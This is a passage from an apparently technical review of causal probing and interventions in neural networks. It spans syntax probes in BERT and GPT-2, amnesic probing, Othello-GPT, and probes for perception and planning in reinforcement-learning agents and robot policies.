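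These steps are designed only to change the probe's output and don't use BERT's prediction. If that prediction then shifts towards *were*, this is evidence that BERT and the probe use some of the same features.

They built 243 sentences on this pattern and edited a large BERT's representations of each one towards both parses, at every layer. With a three-layer distance probe, plural verbs were more probable after the edit towards the *were* parse than after the edit towards the *was* parse at layers 4 to 21. The edit towards the *were* parse also made plural verbs more probable than they were without editing at layers 6 to 14, among others. A second set of 60 sentences had the form *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*. The blank can take an adverb such as *immediately* if the vet ran, or a word such as *she* if the dog scratched the vet. At layers 5 to 19, the predictions again followed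 the chosen parse.

The linear distance probe had a similar but weaker effect. Tucker, Qian and Levy take this as a reason to doubt the usual advice that probes should be simple. The network's response to an edit provides a separate check on whether a complex probe has done its own parsing.

Edits through depth probes did not change BERT's predictions consistently, although these probes read depths accurately. No probe had a consistent effect on a second model, a BERT trained further to answer questions about a passage. In one test, the passage was *The girl saw the boy with the telescope* and the question was *Who had the telescope?* The choice of layer changed this model's answers more than the choice of parse did.

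The probe did produce the intended trees from the edited vectors, so the researchers suggested that the question-answering model might not use the syntax that the probes detect. They conceded that they could not prove this.

### How a second copy hides an effect

A year later, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offered another explanation for such null results. A representation may contain the same information in more than one place. If the probe and the network use different copies, an edit through the probe changes a copy that the network doesn't use.

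For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, both −1 when the verb should be singular and both +1 when it should be plural. The model answers *were* only if the first number, *z*₁, is above zero. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the two numbers, which should be −2 for singular and 2 for plural.

Weights of (0, 2) give the right output for every natural vector, and so do weights of (1, 1). No test of accuracy could tell the two probes apart. Now edit the singular vector *z* = (−1, −1) towards plural, with the loss (*p*(*z*′) − 2)² and δ = 1/8:

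| Probe weights | Gradient at the start | After one step | Final vector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, −16) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | *was* |
| (1, 1) | (−8, −8) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | *were* |

The first probe gives the desired output after one step. It gives *z*₁ no weight, so the gradient with respect to *z*₁ is zero and no number of steps would change it. The model's answer stays the same, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical number. With the second probe, each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 1), and the answer changes once both coordinates are positive.

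A null result from one probe is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the property, because the probe and the network may read it from different places.

### Dropout probes

To train probes that use every copy of the syntactic information, Tucker and colleagues put a dropout layer in front of the probe. During training, this layer sets a random share of the representation's numbers to zero, picking new ones for each batch of examples. A probe that depends on one copy then fails whenever that copy is missing.

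In the two-number example, suppose training zeroes each number half the time. The probe with weights (0, 2) is exactly right when *z*₂ is kept and outputs 0 when *z*₂ is zeroed, so its average squared error is 2. With weights (1, 1), losing one number only halves the output, and the average squared error is 1.5, so training favours the probe that spreads its weight. The researchers turn dropout off before editing.

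They also checked whether BERT's representations are in fact redundant. They split each word's 768 numbers at layer 4 in half and estimated how much information each half and the whole vector hold about the word's depth in the parse tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Two halves with nothing in common could not add up to more than the whole, so their total of 4.8 nats indicates a large overlap. For the question-answering model, the estimates were 2.7 and 2.8 nats for the halves and 2.8 for the whole.

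The estimation method trains a neural network to maximize a lower bound on the information, so the whole vector may hold more than 2.7 nats. The overlap would disappear only if the vector held at least 4.8 nats, enough to distinguish about 120 equally likely depths, and no ordinary sentence has a tree that deep. The overlap therefore looks real unless the estimates for the halves are too high, which can happen when a network overfits a limited sample.

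Adding dropout to the probes produced effects in both cases that had earlier given null results. In BERT, edits made using depth probes with a dropout rate of 0.4 changed the choice between *was* and *were*, so the earlier contrast between distance and depth probably came from the probes. The question-answering model answered *Who was tall?* about sentences like *I saw the men and the women were tall*. Without dropout, the probabilities of its answers differed by at most 2 percent between edits at layer 2 towards one parse and edits towards the other. With a dropout rate of 0.5, they differed by about 20 percent. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like the one with the telescope.

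Dropout explains only part of this reversal. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes over the data, compared with 30 in the earlier study, and with the longer training even an ordinary distance probe had a small effect. They also used a smaller BERT.

Dropout made the effects of the probes' edits larger even though it made the probes less accurate, both at predicting distances and at finding the root. The most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best one for editing. A probe is accurate if it finds enough information to predict the parse, but for an edit it must cover whatever information the network uses. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure would not have favored dropout either, since dropout did not raise the selectivity of their tagging probes with hidden layers.

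Two other models showed no effect at any dropout rate. Both judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in *The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green* and *The keys are green*. One of them had extra training on examples designed to expose shortcuts. On these prompts, both models always answered that the second sentence follows, and no edit changed the probabilities by more than 1 percent. This is stronger evidence than the null results of 2021 that a model doesn't use its representations of syntax, because dropout makes the probe less likely to miss a copy of the syntactic information. It is still not conclusive, because a small effect would be hard to detect in a model that always gives the same confident answer.

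### Supplying the right parse

If a model uses syntax but sometimes gets it wrong, editing its representations towards the correct parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this on the question-answering model with 288 hard prompts like *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green*, followed by *What was green?* The answer is the cabinet because the verb is *was*; if it were *were*, the answer would be the keys. They edited layer 4 towards the correct parse, which they knew because they had generated the sentences from templates. The answers improved, usually more with dropout probes, although the highest dropout rates did worse when they pushed the probe's loss very low.

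Dropout helped modestly here. On a smaller set of prompts used to choose the layer, the best score at layer 4 for word overlap with the correct answer was 73.4 out of 100 with an ordinary distance probe and 75.8 with dropout.

The same edit towards the correct parse did not improve the two inference models on 486 prompts such as *The doctor near the actor danced*, where the model has to judge whether the actor danced. One model always said yes and so was right half the time, which left it plenty of room to improve. The other was already 99 percent correct, so the edit could hardly have helped it. Editing towards the wrong parse would have tested that model better.

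Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had repaired a language model this way four years earlier in *Under the Hood*. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden vector and a memory cell from each word to the next. It often predicted the wrong verb form when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict from the hidden vector and memory cell whether the verb should be singular or plural, and compared sentences where the network later predicted the correct form with those where it did not.

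On the memory cell of the upper layer, the probes' average accuracy was 91 percent for sentences the network got right and 65 percent for those it got wrong. In the sentences it got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared, so the network seemed to have stored the subject's number badly from the start.

Giulianelli and colleagues paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its hidden vectors and memory cells slightly along the probe's gradient towards the correct grammatical number, and then let it process the rest of the sentence. The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions of them. The first gain is only three more correct answers, from 32 to 35 out of 41. The second is better evidence because it comes from 369 sentences, with correct answers rising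 from 261 to 279.

The edit also had little effect on the rest of the sentence. Before the edit, in *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*, the network gave *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*. After it, *suggests* was clearly more probable, and the log-probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb changed by less than 0.03. Across a small set of sentences, the researchers found no strong change in how well the network predicted the text.

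In both studies, the researchers supplied the correct value. The results show that a wrong or poorly stored value can cause an error and that replacing it can prevent the error, but they don't show how the network could find the right value by itself. Giulianelli and colleagues also changed a single property with two possible values, which is a much smaller edit than rewriting a parse tree.

### Partial parses in GPT-2

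A model that predicts the next word has to work with unfinished sentences. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) looked for partial parses in GPT-2. Their main test used openings such as *Even though the band left the party*. If *the party* is the object of *left*, the main clause still needs a subject. If *left* has no object, *the party* can be that subject, as in *Even though the band left the party went on*.

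They describe a partial parse as a stack of small trees, like the one a left-to-right parser builds. At each step, the parser either links the top two trees, in one direction or the other, or takes the next word. After *party*, a link from *left* makes *party* its object. Taking the next word without that link keeps *party* available as the subject of *went*.

Eisape and colleagues trained three probes to predict these steps. The first used the distances and depths of Hewitt and Manning's structural probes. The second passed the vectors of the two words at the top of the stack through a network with hidden layers. The third used no stack and combined the vectors of all the earlier words. The second probe parsed best, and only edits made through it moved GPT-2's continuations in the expected direction.

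At layer 2 of the small GPT-2, an edit towards the reading in which the party goes on made matching continuations about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be about twentyfold.) Eisape and colleagues call their effects small in absolute terms, which is possible because a very improbable continuation can become eight times as likely and remain improbable. For the edits, they trained separate probes with a dropout rate of 0.4, following Tucker and colleagues.

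Edits based on the distance-based probe changed BERT's predictions but did not steer GPT-2's as expected. Yet an ordinary structural probe predicts tree distances from the largest GPT-2 about as well as from BERT-base, with a correlation of 0.85 for both. Either GPT-2 uses partial parses in some other form, or the distance-based probe missed the features GPT-2 uses.

### Removing a property

Researchers can also delete a property from a representation and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe with weights *W*, then projected the representations onto the directions that *W* ignores, so that the probe's output was always zero. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did more than about one point better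 than always guessing the most common label.

Repeating the process handles the kind of redundancy that made the gradient edit misleading. In the two-number example, if the first probe had weights (0, 2), the first round would remove *z*₂. The next probe would then rely on the copy in *z*₁, and the second round would remove that too.

Any deletion can do damage, whatever it deletes, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT-base predicts words correctly about 94 percent of the time when it can see them in the input. The table gives its accuracy after each kind of removal from the last layer:

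| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
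| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly depends on something tied to part of speech. Phrase boundaries are as easy to decode as many properties BERT depends on, but removing them from this layer did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. They found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it, though with six properties they could have detected only a very strong one.

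The evidence is weakest for dependency links, the property closest to a parse tree. The method removed 738 of the space's 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. On BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words, accuracy fell to 4.67 percent in both conditions, so there is no evidence that the type of link matters more than any other information. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct link types back to BERT and retrained its final layer, accuracy on hidden words recovered to only 20 percent, compared with 57 percent originally, so the method had evidently removed much other information too.

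*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares Elazar and colleagues' method with two newer, more precise methods that delete less. In two of three cases, random removal hurt the model more than the original method did, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with the newer methods, and the models recovered better when they received the deleted property again.

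Deleting a property from a network's representations can show that the network needs it, but shows less about how the network uses it, because a general drop in accuracy could have many explanations. Editing the representations towards a chosen parse tests the more specific prediction that *were* will become more likely under one tree and *was* under the other.

### Could the edits be adversarial?

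A tiny, carefully computed change to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers find these adversarial changes by following a gradient, and the edit described here is made in much the same way. It might therefore also exploit some quirk of the network, in which case its effect would show nothing about how the network handles syntax.

Tucker, Qian and Levy reply that an adversarial attack pushes a classifier towards a wrong answer, whereas they choose between two valid readings. They add that an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's is also informative, because it exposes a mismatch between probe and model. The comparison between parses strengthens their case, because random disruption would not be expected to favour *were* under one parse and *was* under the other.

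The edit might still make a plural verb more likely by directly adding information about number. Two nouns joined by *and* usually take a plural verb, so a probe trained on parse trees could pick up features of plurality along with features of structure. The sentences about the dog and the vet help address this concern because their two parses call for different kinds of word and do not depend on number.

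Flexible probes raise a related concern, because Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps made even untrained language models appear to follow a chosen algorithm. That kind of test usually fits the map to the outputs the intervention should produce, whereas Tucker, Qian and Levy fitted their probes only to parse trees, so the probes could not learn what would change BERT's answer.

### Vectors the network would never produce

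An edit may also create a representation that no sentence would produce. The vector (−1, 1) in the redundancy example is such a representation, since the two numbers in a natural vector are always equal. Later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to their normal operation.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this could mislead. They built a small network that answers A if the sum of three units is above zero and B otherwise. The third unit computes max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), which is zero for all natural inputs. To turn a B into an A, they added the average A vector minus the average B vector, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

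Adding it to the natural B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A. But the first two units, which produce the answer for real A inputs, are still at zero. The third unit, now at 0.5, produces the whole effect. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network had used its usual mechanism for A.

Grant and colleagues examined three common ways of editing representations, and all three moved the vectors away from their natural distribution. They did not examine the gradient edit, but nothing in its procedure keeps *z*′ in the natural range. Tucker and colleagues suspected that *z*′ had left this range when their highest dropout rates made answers worse at the lowest losses.

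Moving a vector out of the range is harmless if the later layers are unaffected by movement in that direction. Even when the move does harm, the intervention can still provide evidence, because a consistent shift that fits the chosen parse is hard to explain unless the edited features have some connection to the prediction. The objection is stronger against claims about mechanism, such as the claim that BERT normally uses tree distances to choose its verb.

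As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the intervention with an extra term that pulls each edited vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less successful. They warn that it lowers but does not eliminate the risk of activating unused parts of the network, and they recommend measuring the divergence and repeating the test in different contexts.

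### Damage to other properties

An edit meant for one property can also change others stored in the same directions. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue that more powerful edits carry a greater risk of this. They cite the method of Tucker and colleagues as one where it is hard to separate the effect of editing the target property from the effects of these unintended changes.

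Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how much such edits change information they should leave alone. They used sentences like *the boy with the keys ___ the door*, in which BERT has to choose between *lock* and *locks*. Each edit aimed to change the number of the subject, *boy*, without changing the number of *keys*. To check this, they trained a second set of probes on separate sentences and applied them to the representations before and after each edit.

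Completeness is how fully these probes register the intended change. Preservation, in the table below, is how little their reading of the other noun changes. (Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CP*/(*C* + *P*), which is low if either is low. These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

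| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient edit | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient edit | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

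The gradient edits here come from the literature on adversarial attacks and limit how far each component of a vector can move, so they closely resemble the method of Tucker and colleagues but are not identical to it. In the last layer, they considerably damaged the encoding of the other noun's grammatical number. At layers 1 to 9, however, they were the most reliable methods tested, and two of them reached the best balance of any method at layer 4. AlterRep, which pushes a vector to the other side of linear probes' boundaries, was best only at layers 10 to 12.

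This pattern is moderately encouraging for the syntax experiments, whose effects appeared mostly in early and middle layers. Tucker and colleagues happened to supply correct parses at layer 4. But a parse tree contains far more information than whether one noun is singular or plural, and nobody has measured the completeness and preservation of parse edits in the same way.

Removal performed worst in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the goal of removal itself. An English subject is either singular or plural, so a representation with the number deleted is unlike any the network or the probes have processed. Nullspace projection, which deletes the value, and AlterRep, which replaces it, used the same probes, so the difference between deleting and replacing is unusually clear.

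The more complete edits also changed BERT's behaviour more. BERT had chosen the correct verb 98.6 percent of the time, and AlterRep reversed almost all of its choices. This is expected if BERT uses the subject's number and the measure tracks real changes to it. But the measure still depends on probes, so it has the same problem with redundancy. In the two-number example, a checking probe with weights (0, 2) would rate the edit to (−1, 1) as complete, even though the model still produced *was*.

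## Reading an agent's perception and locating its errors

An agent's mistake can come from its observation, its network's representation of that observation, or its policy. Only the first two are perceptual faults. Suppose a self-driving car enters an intersection while another car is crossing. The other car may be missing from the observation, perhaps because a truck blocks the view. The observation may show the other car, but the network may fail to represent it. Or the network may represent the other car, but the policy may not act on it.

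*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the path from the world to an action as a chain:

*x* → *o* → λ(*x*) → *u*

Here *x* is the physical state, *o* is the observation, λ(*x*) is the representation and *u* is the agent's movement. A fact can be lost at any of the three arrows, and the remedy depends on where. For example, a better sensor helps if a truck blocks the view, but not if the policy ignores cars the agent can already detect.

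### Comparing probes on the observation and the layers

To locate a fault, a researcher can train one probe to predict "car present" from the observation and another to predict it from each layer, then compare the probes' accuracy with what the agent does. The numbers in this table are invented. A car is present half the time, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

| Probe on the observation | Probe on the layer | Action when a car is there | Likely fault |
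|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | Drives on | The observation lacks the car |
| 95% | 60% | Drives on | The network fails to represent the car |
| 95% | 95% | Drives on | The policy does not act on the car |

Probes on several layers can show where the network loses a fact. If probes for the car are 94 percent accurate at layer 1, 93 percent at layer 2 and 60 percent at layer 3, then layer 3 has either discarded the information about the car or put it in a form the probe can't read. This drop can be harmless, because a network that has already selected braking no longer needs to represent the car, so the researcher should check whether the same drop occurs when the agent acts correctly.

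If the observation is a camera image, it needs a more flexible probe than the layers do, because a linear probe on the pixels might score 55 percent even when the car is clearly visible. If the agent has a memory, the observation probe also needs the earlier observations, since the network may represent a car that was visible a moment ago.

These accuracies are averages, and the agent's mistakes may occur mostly in the few cases where the probe is wrong. Suppose the agent has crashed into a car 40 times. If the layer probe detects the car in 38 of those cases, the error is probably in the policy. If it detects the car in only 4, the network probably missed the car in the other 36, even if the probe is 95 percent accurate overall.

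### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

A low score on a layer can also mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a sequence model rather than a reinforcement learning agent. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only a list of the squares played, not the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01 percent of the time.

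Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 to 28.9 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 percent, compared with at least 25.4 percent on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

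A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but labelled discs "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. The linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent.

To see why the labels matter, suppose the network stores one number for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and another for whether that player is black. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum of the two numbers can express this rule, just as none can detect whether exactly one of two activations is high. A linear probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. About 47 percent of the squares were occupied, so a probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the disc's colour would be wrong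 on about 23 percent of squares, close to the error rate Li and colleagues found.

Othello-GPT almost always made legal moves, which suggested that the linear probe did poorly because of a problem with the probe, not because the model failed to represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also used "my piece" labels and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version of the model.

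Both groups also edited the representations to check that the model used them. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time with a gradient edit like the one for parse trees, repeating it at successive layers because the next layer partly undid it. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been recalling memorised games.

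Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations, with 0.10 errors for flipped discs and 0.02 for erased ones. But they found that late in the game, the model often represented all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. It may have a shortcut for those positions, in which case a mistake in the decoded board would not always cause a mistake in the move.

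### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses observation probes to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, so its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the results of its actions. It has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one time step to the next and update three times per step. Each layer has 32 activations for every square.

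The probes looked for two concepts at each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The researchers labelled each square according to what the agent did in the rest of the episode. A probe on a single square's activations had only 160 weights (32 activations times five classes), so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself.

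Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be fairly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct and the fraction of the true cases that it finds. The macro score averages the five classes equally, so that probe would score badly.

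Linear probes on all three layers scored far higher than baseline probes on the raw observation. Scores varied little by layer, with layer 2 slightly better than layer 1. Adding the surrounding squares to the probes' input helped the baseline considerably but barely helped the layer probes, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square's position.

The observation in Sokoban shows the whole board, so the baseline scores low because a linear map can't turn the board into a plan, not because facts are missing. The probes' scores also rose when the agent was made to stand still for the first five steps. The board did not change during those steps, but the layers continued to update, which is further evidence that the network computes the plan.

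To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent took the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's direction for a class, *w*ₖ, to the activations *g* at the relevant squares:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route, both with these additions and with directions from randomly initialised probes.

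| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did much better in most conditions, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. But the random directions were surprisingly effective. Their results had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so some of them probably worked most of the time. Almost any disturbance to the short route may sometimes send the agent down the long one. The evidence is therefore strongest for box pushes at layer 3, where random directions rarely worked, and for the agent's own route.

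These probes can't detect perceptual faults, because their labels come from the agent's behaviour rather than the state of the world. If the agent overlooked a wall and planned a route through it, an accurate probe would show the moves it attempted but not that it had overlooked the wall.

### Facts the policy does not act on

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that seems to represent its goal without always pursuing it. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner instead. They could predict whether it would go to the cheese or the corner with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. Always predicting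 the cheese would have been 71.4 percent accurate.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activations marked the cheese's position. They identified these channels by looking at the activations, not by training probes. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The channels tracked the cheese around the maze, so the network may have detected it even when the agent went to the corner.

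Mini and colleagues tested whether they could redirect the agent by changing these channels. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely action at a key junction in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement still changed the action in 11 percent, so the channels also carry some other information.

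Next, they removed the cheese and set a single activation in one channel to a high value, as if the cheese were at that point. The agent often went there, but it was harder to steer to targets far from its usual path to the corner. They measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, much as BERT has more than one copy of its syntactic information.

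Researchers have recently found similar gaps between representation and action in robots. Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on models trained on images and text. They receive camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes two probes on each of the 33 layers of one such policy, OpenVLA. The first predicts whether 224 statements about objects are true, such as that one object is behind another. The second does the same for 12 statements about the robot's actions, such as that it has grasped something. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that task-relevant information is linearly decodable in every robot policy the researchers tested.

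*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed with four policies that decodable information does not always guide the robot. The researchers kept each scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot moved towards each object.

| Setting | Policy | Object now requested | Object originally requested |
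|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Linear probes could still identify the newly requested object with high accuracy. Language also had some effect on the policies. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on the same simulated tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 percent.

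In this case, the policy may have failed to represent where the requested object is, rather than failed to act on a fact it represents. A probe can recover the object's name because the instruction contains it, but to pick up the right object, the policy also has to connect the name to a place in the image. Jiang and colleagues found that attention from the object's name could stay on the original object, so the network may represent "the request is for the milk" but not "the requested object is on the left". A probe for the requested object's position would help to settle this.

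Other evidence suggests that the robots' vision still works in such cases. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a policy that chose the wrong object but kept following it after it was moved. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a test of vision-language models controlling a simulated body, one breakdown attributes only 23 percent of failures to perception, meaning that the target was in view and the model did not acknowledge it. Fixed rules assign the labels from logs of the runs, so the labels can't show whether the model failed to represent the target or represented it but failed to respond.

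Researchers can also train a probe to predict failure directly. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a recurrent probe that reads a robot policy's activations at every step, scores the risk of failure and predicts which of ten types of failure it would be. A probe trained on failures could give useful warning, but it doesn't by itself show which fact the robot got wrong.

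### When the probe disagrees with the world

If a probe trained on daytime driving indicates an empty road when there is a car in the fog, the network may have missed the car, or it may have represented the car in a way that was absent from the probe's training data. The probe gives the same reading in both cases. This problem is hard to avoid because agents often make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, where probes are also least reliable.

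If the agent brakes for the car, the probe is probably wrong. If it drives on, the probe's reading is more credible but not certain, since the agent may have perceived the car without its policy responding to it. The researcher can also test the probe on foggy scenes that the agent handles well. High accuracy there would suggest that fog alone does not make the probe inaccurate.

Another check is to train a new probe on labelled foggy scenes. If the new probe detects the car, the representation already contained the information. The network may still be at fault, because the rest of it may be unable to use the information in that form. An intervention can test whether it does. If adding the direction for "car" makes the agent brake, the policy responds to what the probe measures.

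Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared the true state, the decoded state and the action. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and used probes to decode a map of where it represented itself and the goal. The text prompt showed the entire grid, so missing observations could not have caused the model's errors. The decoded maps were only approximate, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be reasonable on the model's map.

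Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's representations held more information about the layout before reasoning and more about the next move afterwards. A probe for the goal's position could therefore become less accurate even if the model made no mistake.

### Agreement with earlier mistakes

Probes can also fail more systematically, as Kim, In and colleagues found in *PAIR* (May 2026). They studied language agents that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. They wanted to use the agent's activations to judge whether each step was correct and reward it accordingly during training.

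To test this, they paired histories that led to the same step. One history in each pair was correct. In the other, a language model had rewritten one earlier step to include an error, such as misreading a tool's output. Because the judged step was identical, any difference in the probe's performance had to come from the history. Linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B did much worse after faulty histories.

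Kim and colleagues suspected that the probes were measuring whether a step agreed with what came before, rather than whether it was correct. Agreement and correctness are hard to tell apart when the history is correct, because a step that fits is usually right. So they built a test set in which wrong steps fitted the history and correct steps contradicted it by repairing an earlier error. All three hidden-state probes had an AUROC at or below 0.5, meaning they did no better than chance or tended to rank the wrong steps higher. An agent trained with these scores as rewards could learn to persist in its mistakes.

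The paper describes this test in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, every step followed a faulty history, but according to the appendix, the wrong steps followed correct histories and the right steps followed faulty ones. With the second design, a probe could score below chance just by detecting that a history contained an error. Kim and colleagues had also trained the probes only on correct histories, which gave them no examples for learning to separate agreement from correctness. The result shows that such probes can mislead, but not that the hidden states lack information about correctness.

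Features of the model's attention held up better. They measure how concentrated each head's attention is and how much of it goes to earlier steps or the current one. PAIR, the paper's method, passes these features and the hidden-state probe's score to a second linear classifier. On ToolBench, one of two sets of tool-use tasks, PAIR reached an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.765 for a probe on the last hidden state.

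The same problem could affect a probe for perception. If an agent wrongly registers an intersection as empty and then plans as if it were, the probe's later readings might agree with each other and still be wrong. Checking them requires an independent record of the world, such as the simulator's.

### Inferring blind spots from behaviour

Researchers who can't access an agent's activations can look for patterns in its mistakes. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) tried to separate blind spots, which are features an actor can't observe, from execution noise, which covers all other mistakes. Their method works for people as well as machines, but it requires an observer with access to the true state and the best policy.

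Let *b* be the set of blind spots and η the share of actions chosen at random. For the *i*th recorded action *a*ᵢ, let *o*ᵢ be the true state with the blind-spot features removed. The actor fills in the missing features with some assumption, giving an imagined state *s*, and takes the best action for *s* except when noise intervenes. Given all the recorded actions *D*, Bayes's rule gives

P(*b*, η | *D*) ∝ P(*b*) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(*s* | *o*ᵢ) π*(*a*ᵢ | *s*, η)

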